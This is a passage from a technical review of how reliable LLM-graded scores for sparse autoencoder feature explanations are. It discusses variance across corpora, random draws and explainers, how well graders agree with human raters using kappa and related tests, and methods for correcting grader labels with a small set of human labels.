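| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
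| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Paraphrasing an explanation hardly changed its simulation or detection score. Gemini Flash both wrote and graded the paraphrases, which might have made their wording easy for it to recognise. But when GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the Pythia explanations, the intraclass correlation (ICC) was still 0.80 for simulation and 0.87 for detection.

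Changing the explainer had little effect on detection scores overall, but it changed which features ranked highest. For Pythia, the lift of 2.6 implies that the two top-ten lists shared only one feature. Ties may be one reason, because with 20 texts, detection scores move in steps of 0.05. Many features can therefore have the same high score, and the program picks among them arbitrarily.

Fuzzing had a low ICC whichever pipeline choice changed, and van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on it alone. However, their average fuzzing scores were mostly between 0.51 and 0.57, hardly better than chance, while the better graders in the 2024 comparison had a median of 0.76. The audit's version of fuzzing may therefore have been too short or too hard to separate good explanations from bad ones. If so, we can infer little from its low ICC about versions that do separate them.

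### Why random draws did so much damage

The negative ICCs for simulation have an odd cause. These are the average simulation scores in the five draws:

| Model | Draw 0 | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

If the program had drawn passages independently for each feature, random differences would nearly cancel out over 239 Pythia features, and the averages would typically differ by only a few hundredths. There would also be no reason for two unrelated models to follow the same pattern. Something must have changed for all features at once. Perhaps each draw used the same random seed for all features, which would pick passages from the same positions in each feature's list or put the test texts in the same order. The pattern also appears in the purity scores, and the paper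 does not discuss it.

A shift that affects all features equally adds variation within each feature but none between features, so it can push the ICC below zero. Removing the shifts, using a rough correction based on the published averages and standard deviations, would give a simulation ICC of about 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus. The ranking of features was still very unstable, but if a study compared two SAEs on the same draws, both averages might shift together.

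For feature 2208 of the Pythia SAE, the explanations from all five draws were nearly identical and concerned algebraic equations. Their simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18, which roughly follow the averages above. Their detection score was 0.65 every time. Similar explanations therefore do not guarantee stable scores.

For detection, the averages barely moved between draws, and the low ICC probably has a simpler explanation. The standard deviation between features was only about 0.05 to 0.06, so one different answer out of 20 changed a score by about as much as the typical difference between features. Averaging over m independent draws would help:

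ICC of the average = m × ICC / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

With ten draws, the detection ICC would rise from 0.18 to 0.68 for Pythia and from 0.07 to 0.43 for Apertus. Ten draws use 200 texts, as many as Paulo and colleagues used for each feature. The audit's detection results are therefore stronger evidence against short tests than against detection itself.

### Shares of variance

Van der Ben and colleagues also estimated how much each choice contributed to the variation in scores. They modeled a score as an overall average plus separate effects of the feature and of each choice. They then estimated the variance of each effect and divided it by the total to get that effect's share. These shares exaggerate differences in effect size because variances are squared. If changing the draw moves scores by 0.20 and changing the architecture moves them by 0.05, the first effect is four times as large but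 has 16 times the variance. With no other effects, the shares would be 94% and 6%.

The estimated shares, again for Pythia and then Apertus, are as follows.

| Score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | SAE architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38% / 39% | 50% / 47% | 5% / 5% | 4% / 5% | 2% / 3% |
| Detection | 60% / 46% | 20% / 17% | 11% / 9% | 8% / 13% | 1% / 15% |
| Fuzzing | 48% / 29% | 11% / 8% | 11% / 6% | 29% / 57% | 0% / 0% |
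| Purity | 24% / 23% | 63% / 62% | 7% / 9% | 7% / 5% | 0% / 1% |

Each set of shares adds up to 100%, apart from rounding, so it includes no share for stable differences between features, even though the printed formula counts them in the total. The 2% for simulation is therefore architecture's share of the variation from these five sources, not of all variation in scores. The paper's text gives slightly different figures, such as 59% instead of 50% for draws in Pythia's simulation scores, but in both versions the four pipeline choices together account for far more of the variation than architecture does.

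### Does this rule out comparing SAEs?

The results are a good reason not to compare scores between papers that used different texts or explainers, but they are weaker evidence against comparisons within one study. Suppose SAE A scores 0.70 and SAE B scores 0.60 on the Pile, and they score 0.55 and 0.45 on Wikipedia. The corpus affects the scores more than the architecture does, but A leads by 0.10 on both corpora.

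To find out whether an SAE keeps its lead when the pipeline changes, researchers have to test each SAE under each pipeline. The audit compared the architectures under only one pipeline, so it can't show whether their order would change under another. Testing every combination of its corpora, draws, explainers, wordings and architectures would have taken 480 conditions, and the audit has 18. Testing the three architectures on all five draws, however, would have taken only 15.

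Puri and colleagues crossed SAE size with explanation source on a small scale. They scored SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, using both their own explanations and those on Neuronpedia.

| Explanations | Purity, smaller SAE | Purity, larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Puri and colleagues | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Neuronpedia | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Changing the explanations moved purity by about 0.10, while changing the SAE moved it by only 0.03 or 0.04. But the smaller SAE scored higher on purity and the other two activation-based scores with both sets of explanations, so a choice that moves every score can still leave the ranking of the SAEs unchanged.

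The audit may also understate the differences between architectures. Van der Ben and colleagues measure them with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and call all the differences for Apertus small. But in their table, detection scores average 0.70 for BatchTopK and 0.62 for Matryoshka, and the standard deviations imply a d of about 0.7, between medium and large on the paper's own scale. This gap is hard to attribute to the architecture, though, because the same BatchTopK SAE averaged only 0.62 in the explainer experiment. It may come from which features and texts the researchers happened to include.

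### When a feature belongs to one kind of text

A feature's score can differ between corpora even if the grader makes no mistakes. The explainer's description of feature 7223 was about bacterial species on the Pile and computer viruses on GitHub code. Both may be right, if the feature responds to infection in a broad sense. A feature for Python code could score well on GitHub and badly on Wikipedia. The audit reduces this problem by including only features that activated at least once in each of the four corpora, but one weak activation on Wikipedia is enough to meet the requirement for that corpus.

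Van der Ben and colleagues reply that scores were unstable even between the Pile and C4, both general text. They cite a lift of 0.68 for the top ten features by simulation, "on both models". But their table gives 0.68 for all the corpora on Pythia, and 0.97 for Apertus. Publishing the ICC for the Pile and C4 alone would settle the question. Until then, the low ICCs across corpora could be partly noise and partly real differences in what the features respond to.

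Scores can also stay similar when the explanations change in meaning. For feature 63699 of the Apertus SAE, the explanations from four datasets were about headings (the Pile), physical properties (C4), attributed statements (Wikipedia) and assembly language (GitHub). The simulation scores were all between 0.68 and 0.82. Anyone who saw only those scores might think the four explanations agreed.

### Changing the grader

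Because Gemini Flash did all the grading, the audit does not measure the effect of changing the grader. It also does not state the exact version or temperature, or repeat identical calls, so some of the variation it attributes to pipeline choices may be random variation in Gemini's answers. Random answers would also have lowered the ICC across paraphrases, so they can't explain much of the variation in simulation scores, where that ICC was 0.86 or higher. They could explain much of it in fuzzing scores, where the ICC was about 0.25.

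In *FADE*, Puri and colleagues had GPT-4o rate about 288,000 texts for how clearly they expressed a concept, and checked how often other models gave the same rating.

| Grader | Texts GPT-4o rated 0 | Texts GPT-4o rated 1 | Texts GPT-4o rated 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 64% | 22% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77% | 10% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 15% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (compressed) | 89% | 32% | 93% |
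| GPT-4o mini | 93% | 45% | 79% |

Larger models generally agreed more with GPT-4o, but people did not rate the texts, so this agreement doesn't show that the ratings were right. Even GPT-4o mini matched fewer than half of GPT-4o's middle ratings, which supports dropping middle ratings from purity. The smallest model had trouble with the format, and apparently only 9% of its ratings were usable.

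The high percentages for texts rated 0 can overstate how well the graders agree. GPT-4o gave a 0 to 85% of all texts, so a grader that always answered 0 would agree with it 85% of the time. GPT-4o mini agreed with it about 88% of the time. GPT-4o mini also gave a 1 or 2 to roughly 16,000 texts that GPT-4o had rated 0, almost as many as the 19,716 that GPT-4o had rated 2. If many of those ratings were 2s, the two graders could give the same feature very different purity scores. *FADE* does not report how much the final scores changed, so we can't say whether the grader affects them more than the draw or the corpus does.

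Mercorio, Pallucchini and colleagues (2025), in *SFAL*, try to depend less on a grader by checking whether features with similar explanations also tend to occur together.

### Choosing harder negative examples

The audit also kept one choice fixed that could matter a great deal, which is how to pick the inactive texts. It drew them at random. Suppose feature 2,041 has two candidate explanations, the accurate "statements of a maximum permitted amount" and the overly broad "numbers and quantities". If the grader applies both perfectly, the accurate one scores 1.00 on detection. The broad one also accepts all ten active texts, and its score depends on the inactive ones:

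| Inactive texts | Texts that mention a quantity | Score of the broad explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 of 10 | 0.95 |
| Similar to the active ones | 8 of 10 | 0.60 |

The harder test increases the gap between the explanations from 0.05 to 0.40. It might also improve reliability, because ICC rises when the differences between features grow relative to the noise. No one appears to have tested this.

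Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, choose inactive sentences that closely resemble the active ones. They report that these sentences better expose wrong explanations, and that existing methods tend to produce overly broad explanations. Scores from this test are not comparable with scores from random texts, since the same explanation will usually score lower on the similar sentences.

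A grader can also help build counterexamples. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied features that seemed to represent reasoning. A language model searched for texts that activated a feature but contained no reasoning, and for texts that contained reasoning but did not activate it. They also inserted a few words associated with the feature into ordinary text. This was enough to activate 45% to 90% of the candidate features, depending on the setting, according to the conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* A detection test with random inactive texts could easily miss this problem.

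### The stability check and the reporting list

Van der Ben and colleagues propose that researchers check their scores before using them to compare SAEs. The researchers would repeat the evaluation several times while changing one factor, preferably the random draw because changing it takes few resources. The scores pass if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the lift is at least 2. None of the audit's four scores reached an ICC of 0.5 across draws or corpora.

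The requirement for lift is very lenient. Two random top-ten lists from 239 features share an average of 0.4 features, so lists can pass with an average overlap below one. A researcher who wants to study the ten best features would do better to look at the overlap directly and decide how many of the ten need to reappear.

Even the ICC requirement can be too strict for a study that reports only averages over many features, because averaging largely cancels out independent noise. Shifts in the average between draws are a more serious problem for such a study than changes in how the features rank.

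The audit also recommends that every study report:

- the name, size and subject matter of the corpus
- the number of activating passages and how the researchers selected them
- the number of random draws
- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability

The list omits the grader, so a study could report every item without naming the model that produced its scores. For others to repeat the grading, the study would also need to report the grader's version, prompt, temperature and output format, the number of unreadable replies, and how the program handled them. The list also omits the choice of inactive texts.

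The stability check has a similar gap, because it never sends the grader the same input twice. Repeating an input unchanged would show how much of the instability comes from the grader alone. At one call per score, repeating all four scores for 239 Pythia features would have added 956 calls to the 23,665 the audit made for that model.

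## Safety ratings and odd-one-out tests: comparing graders with people

Scores that stay the same across draws, explainers and repeated calls can still differ from the scores people would give. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and people rate the same features for safety. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) gave people and models an odd-one-out test in which every question has a known right answer.

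### Rating 500 features for safety

SAFER examines a reward model, which scores chatbot answers to provide a training signal for a chatbot. Shi and colleagues looked for the features that differed most in activity between the preferred and rejected answers in a safety dataset. GPT-4o rated these features from 1 (no safety relevance) to 5 (strongly safety-related), and the researchers kept 32 that received a 5. Unlike the graders that labelled Neuronpedia explanations, GPT-4o saw the active tokens, their activations and the surrounding text.

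To check the ratings, people and GPT-4o rated 500 random features using the same prompt. More than 80% of the ratings matched exactly, about 15% differed by one or two points, and none differed by more.

Very different sets of ratings would fit these figures. Here is an invented one:

| Ratings from people and GPT-4o | Features |
|---|---|
| Both give 1 | 425 |
| One gives 1, the other 2 or 3 | 50 |
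| One gives 4, the other 5 | 25 |

In this example, 85% of the ratings match and none differ by more than two points. But no feature gets a 5 from both raters, and 5 is the only rating that puts a feature on SAFER's list.

The real ratings are probably better than that. GPT-4o's ratings of 100 random features spread broadly over the scale, so the matches are unlikely to be nearly all 1s. If people and GPT-4o each used the five ratings equally often, they would match by chance 20% of the time, and 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.75.

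### Why rare labels inflate agreement

Suppose a grader and a person each label 200 features, and each calls 90% of them "not safety".

| | Person: safety | Person: not safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: safety | 5 | 15 |
| Grader: not safety | 15 | 165 |

The grader and the person agree on 170 of the 200 features, or 85%. But each calls only 10% of the features safety-related, so they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore 0.03 / 0.18, or 0.17. The person accepts only 5 of the 20 features that the grader calls safety-related. If each had called half the features safety-related, the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

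*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), a study of steering models by changing their features, has a milder version of this problem. A large Qwen3 model and a panel of three psychologists judged which of 723 candidate features were valid. The model kept 286, the psychologists kept 138, and 103 were kept by both. The paper emphasises that the model found 75% of the psychologists' features. However, the same counts give 70% agreement overall and a kappa of only 0.31, and the psychologists rejected 64% of the features that the model kept. The final procedure sensibly has a psychologist check the model's labels.

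For SAFER, a five-by-five table of human ratings against GPT-4o's would show how closely the two agree. Readers could use it to calculate kappa and see how many of GPT-4o's 5s people also rated 5. Shi and colleagues would also need to report how many people rated each feature and how well they agreed with each other. A second sample, from the features with the largest differences in activity, would be even more useful, because those are the features for which SAFER relies on GPT-4o.

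Some indirect evidence suggests that the list is sound. Shi and colleagues used the 32 features to choose 5% of the training examples and swapped the preferred and rejected answers in them. The smaller reward model's safety score fell from 92.3 to 71.8, while its score on ordinary chat did not fall. When they swapped a random 5% instead, the safety score was 92.8. The chosen features therefore do concern safety as a group, but the ranking by activity may explain this, rather than GPT-4o's ratings.

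### Finding the text that does not belong

Paulo and Belrose use a test called intruder detection, which needs no explanations or definitions. A rater sees five short texts, four that activate a feature and one, the intruder, that does not. For the invented feature 2,041, the four might be a tablet dose, a lift's load plate, a cabin-bag limit and an essay rule, with a weather report as the intruder. A feature's score is the share of tests in which the rater finds the intruder, and guessing gives a score of 20%.

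The four texts have their active tokens marked, as in fuzzing. The intruder has random tokens marked, about as many as the other texts have on average. The number of marks therefore does little to identify the intruder, although scattered marks may still look odd to a careful reader.

The human raters were the authors, who took about 10 to 20 tests per feature for most of the 105 features from a small language model. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the texts came from the feature's strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 50 tests per feature, and its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. With 105 features, the uncertainty range for that correlation is roughly 0.76 to 0.88.

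Claude mostly scored features as less interpretable than the authors did, so a count of interpretable features based on its scores would probably be too low. That is the safer error when claiming that features make sense to people. A newer model's scores might make the count too high, because the model could find patterns that people would miss.

Other people might score lower than the authors, who designed the test, knew how the software chose intruders and had long experience of SAE features. The authors also saw several tests for the same feature and could learn from one to the next, while the model started afresh each time. They shuffled the order of the features to limit this advantage.

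The two authors' scores, based on only three to five tests per feature, correlated at 0.87 across 40 features. On those features, Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one author's and 0.69 with the other's. These samples are too small to show whether Claude agrees with people as well as people agree with each other.

Other models took the test too. The table gives Pearson correlations for 56 features.

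| Grader | With people | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.83 | – |

The stronger models agree more with Claude than with people. They may share errors with Claude, but random noise in the human scores could also explain the gap, because noise lowers any correlation. The human scores are much noisier because people took fewer tests per feature than the models, which took 100 each.

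Removing the explanation did not bring the scores closer to people's. Across the 105 features, human intruder scores correlated at 0.77 with fuzzing scores and 0.75 with model intruder scores, but only 0.48 with detection scores. A small text-embedding model, which compares the texts' meanings without a language-model grader, reached 0.78 after some extra training. Intruder detection is still simpler to interpret, because a badly written explanation can't lower the score.

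One feature's score from ten tests can easily be off by 15 percentage points, as can an estimate from ten sampled calls. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies the method to a model of protein structure, uses 24 to 54 tests per feature and counts a feature as interpretable at 50% accuracy. A rater who guessed would reach 50% on at most one feature in a thousand. Of the paper's 141 features, 61 met the weaker standard of beating chance at the 5% significance level.

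### ScopeSAE's check, and two repeatable graders

Like SAFER, *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports how often GPT-4o's ratings matched human ones. The ratings, from 1 to 5, measure how consistent the pattern is across a feature's texts. On 100 features, 91% of the ratings matched, 7% differed by one point and 2% by two.

GPT-4o's ratings of ScopeSAE features averaged 4.44, which makes chance agreement fairly high but also limits how high it can be. If the checked features had the same average and both raters had the same distribution of ratings, chance agreement would be highest with 86% fives and 14% ones. Two raters would then match 76% of the time by chance, and kappa would still be 0.63. ScopeSAE's check is therefore decent evidence even without a published kappa. The same calculation isn't possible for SAFER because its paper gives no average for its 500 features.

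The errors are also small compared with ScopeSAE's lead of 0.19 points over the next-best method. The mismatches average 0.11 points per feature, so even if they all went in one direction, they would move the average rating by only 0.11. Variation among the 100 features sampled from each method is probably a bigger source of uncertainty.

Zeng and colleagues' other comparison is much weaker. People and GPT-4o sorted 100 features into four types, such as "word family" and "semantic concept", but the paper compares only the share of features in each type. People put 31% of features in the first type and GPT-4o put 33% there, and the other shares were also close. These shares are possible whether the two agreed on 94 of the features or on none.

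A grader can also be very repeatable and still agree poorly with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people and two small open-weight models scored 300 answers from an old chatbot from 0 to 100. These were answers to questions, not features. Each model scored every answer three times.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
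| Pearson correlation with average human score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average score compared with people's | 23 points higher | 10 points higher |

Llama was the more repeatable grader, but its ratings were further from people's. Disagreement among the people can't explain the gap, because the average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.97. A researcher could correct the leniency by subtracting 23 points, but the answers would still be ranked in the wrong order.

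The averages also hide large differences between topics. Llama's correlation with people was 0.59 on factual questions and 0.03 on mathematics. A feature grader might judge explanations about weapons well and explanations about law badly, so a study of safety labels should report agreement by topic if it has enough features.

### Running a comparison with people

If 10% of an SAE's features are safety-related, a random sample of 100 contains about ten of them, too few to show how well the grader recognises them. Researchers can instead draw equal numbers of features from each level of the grader's score. Because this sample doesn't match the SAE's mix of scores, they then need to weight each feature by how common its score level is in the SAE to estimate agreement for the whole SAE.

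Human raters should not see the grader's answers. *Many Are My Names* (2026) tested a grader that describes how amplifying a feature changes a model's output and lists the outputs that show the change. The raters received the grader's description along with each output. The grader had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.98 against their labels. The recall may be too high, because people who have read a description of one effect are less likely to notice another that the grader missed.

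*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) uses a more careful design. A language model writes new texts to fit a feature, and the feature scores lower if it is inactive on them. This is fair only if the texts do fit, so raters judged 102 texts without knowing where each came from. The set mixed real activating texts, texts the model had written for unrelated features, and 62 texts that had failed to activate the feature they were written for. Raters judged 79% of those 62 "indistinguishable" from the feature's usual texts, compared with 83% of the real activating texts. The study used only features with high explanation scores, so the result may not hold for vaguer features.

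At least two people, preferably more, should rate every feature independently. Their agreement with each other is the benchmark for the grader. In *Many Are My Names*, two people agreed on 93% of outputs, with a kappa of 0.85, so the grader, at 92% accuracy, did about as well as a second person would. If the people had agreed on only 70%, the definition would have needed revision before anyone could judge the grader.

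The right statistic depends on the scale:

| Grader's output | Main statistic | Also report |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Cohen's kappa | Two-by-two table |
| Ratings from 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa | Full table of ratings |
| Scores from 0 to 1 | Spearman correlation or ICC | Average difference from people |

Weighted kappa treats a large disagreement as worse than a small one:

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared difference / average squared difference expected by chance)

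The two raters of 40 features in *From Input to Output* reached 0.84 on this measure. Weighted kappa can overstate agreement when only one of the possible ratings, such as 5, matters to a study. In the invented SAFER ratings above, ordinary kappa is about 0.20, but weighted kappa is about 0.78 if the disagreements split evenly, because the ratings are never far apart. You can't tell from either number that people and GPT-4o never gave the same feature a 5.

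One statistic is rarely enough for soft scores. In *C²R* (2026), three people and GPT-5-mini predicted the activity of 30 features. Their predictions matched 97.3% of the time, but the resulting feature scores had a Pearson correlation of only 0.74. Both figures can be right if most features have similar scores, because a few mismatches can then change their order.

Intervals matter most when the label is rare. In the 200-feature example, the margin of error for the 85% agreement is about 5 percentage points, but the interval for kappa runs from about −0.1 to 0.44. The bootstrap is a simple way to get such intervals. A program draws 200 features from the sample with replacement, recalculates kappa, repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that covers the middle 95% of the results.

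### Can the grader replace a person?

Someone still has to decide whether a kappa of, say, 0.6 is good enough. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) replace this decision by comparing the grader with each human rater. They recommend at least three raters and 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one person at a time. Suppose raters A, B and C have labelled 100 features. For each feature, a program checks whether the grader or A agrees more closely with B and C. If the grader does better on 12 features, A does better on 18, and they tie on 70, then the grader is at least as good as A on 82% of features, and A is at least as good as the grader on 88%.

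Rater A leads the grader by 0.06, but the test allows the grader a margin because it is cheaper than human raters. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. The grader beats A if a significance test shows that A's lead is smaller than the margin. Here, the grader beats A with a margin of 0.2 (p = 0.006) but not with a margin of 0.1 (p = 0.23). The program repeats this for B and C and corrects for running several tests. The grader passes if it beats at least half the human raters.

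The margin is another cut-off that strongly affects whether a model passes. Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, none of them about features. Almost every model passed with margins above 0.3, and almost none did with margins below 0.05.

Rare labels are a problem here too. Suppose all three people call the same 6 of 100 features safety-related, and each also picks 4 that the others reject. A grader that always answers "not safety" does worse than A on the 6 shared features but better on the 4 that only A picked. A's lead is only 0.02, so the grader passes even with a margin of 0.1, without finding a single safety feature. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for skewed labels, which safety studies would need.

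*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) draws three human labels for each item and replaces one with the grader's. It then compares agreement within the all-human and mixed panels using Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for any number of raters. By default, the grader passes if the test shows that replacing a human with the grader raises disagreement by less than 10%. Because alpha corrects for chance, the grader that always answers "not safety" would fail, lowering alpha from 0.56 to 0.25 in the example.

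This version also doesn't require the same people to label every item, which suits a project where many people each rate a few features. In tests of 18 models on 20 datasets, again not about features, graders passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%). About 100 items were often enough. On one dataset with independently known right answers, 8 of the 9 graders at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate graders did.

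When people barely agree with each other, adding a random grader hardly lowers agreement further. In simulations, random graders began to pass the test once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using it only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

### Correcting many grader labels with a few human ones

A grader that fails these tests may still be useful for estimating a total. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small set of human labels with many machine labels in a way that gives valid confidence intervals however poor the machine is. For an average, the formula, as *PERRY* (2025) sets it out, is

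estimate = average grader label on all features + average of (human label − grader label) on the sample

Suppose a grader labels 10,000 features and marks 13% as safety-related. People label a random 500 of the 10,000 and mark 50 as safety-related. The grader marks 60 of the same 500, wrongly including 12 and missing 2. The average correction is (2 − 12) / 500, or −2 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 13% − 2% = 11%.

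The human labels alone would give an estimate of 10%, with a margin of error of 2.6 points. The combined estimate is higher because the grader labeled 12% of the sample as safety features but 13% of the whole set, which suggests that the sample contained slightly too few. The combined estimate has a margin of 1.5 points because the grader and the people differ on only 14 features. People would have to label about 1,500 features to get the same margin without the grader.

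A worse grader can make the estimate less precise. Suppose it still labels 60 of the 500 as safety features, but 40 of those labels are wrong and it misses 30 real safety features. The estimate is again 11%, but its margin of error is now 3.3 points, wider than with the human labels alone. This grader agrees with people 86% of the time, which again seems good only because safety features are rare.

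*PPI++* (2023) addresses this problem by giving the grader's labels a weight λ:

estimate = λ × average grader label on all features + average of (human label − λ × grader label) on the sample

With λ = 1 this is the original formula, and with λ = 0 the grader has no effect. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased, even if the grader is biased. The method sets λ from the data to make the interval as narrow as possible. For the worse grader, the best λ is about 0.27, and the margin falls to 2.5 points, barely better than using people alone. For the better grader, the best λ is about 0.8, and the margin falls from 1.5 to 1.3 points.

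This method also works for soft scores, and it does not need the separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity that the prevalence correction for yes-or-no labels requires. A study could use it to correct an SAE's average explanation score. The human-labeled sample must represent the whole set, so it is not enough for people to label only the doubtful features that a program refers to them.
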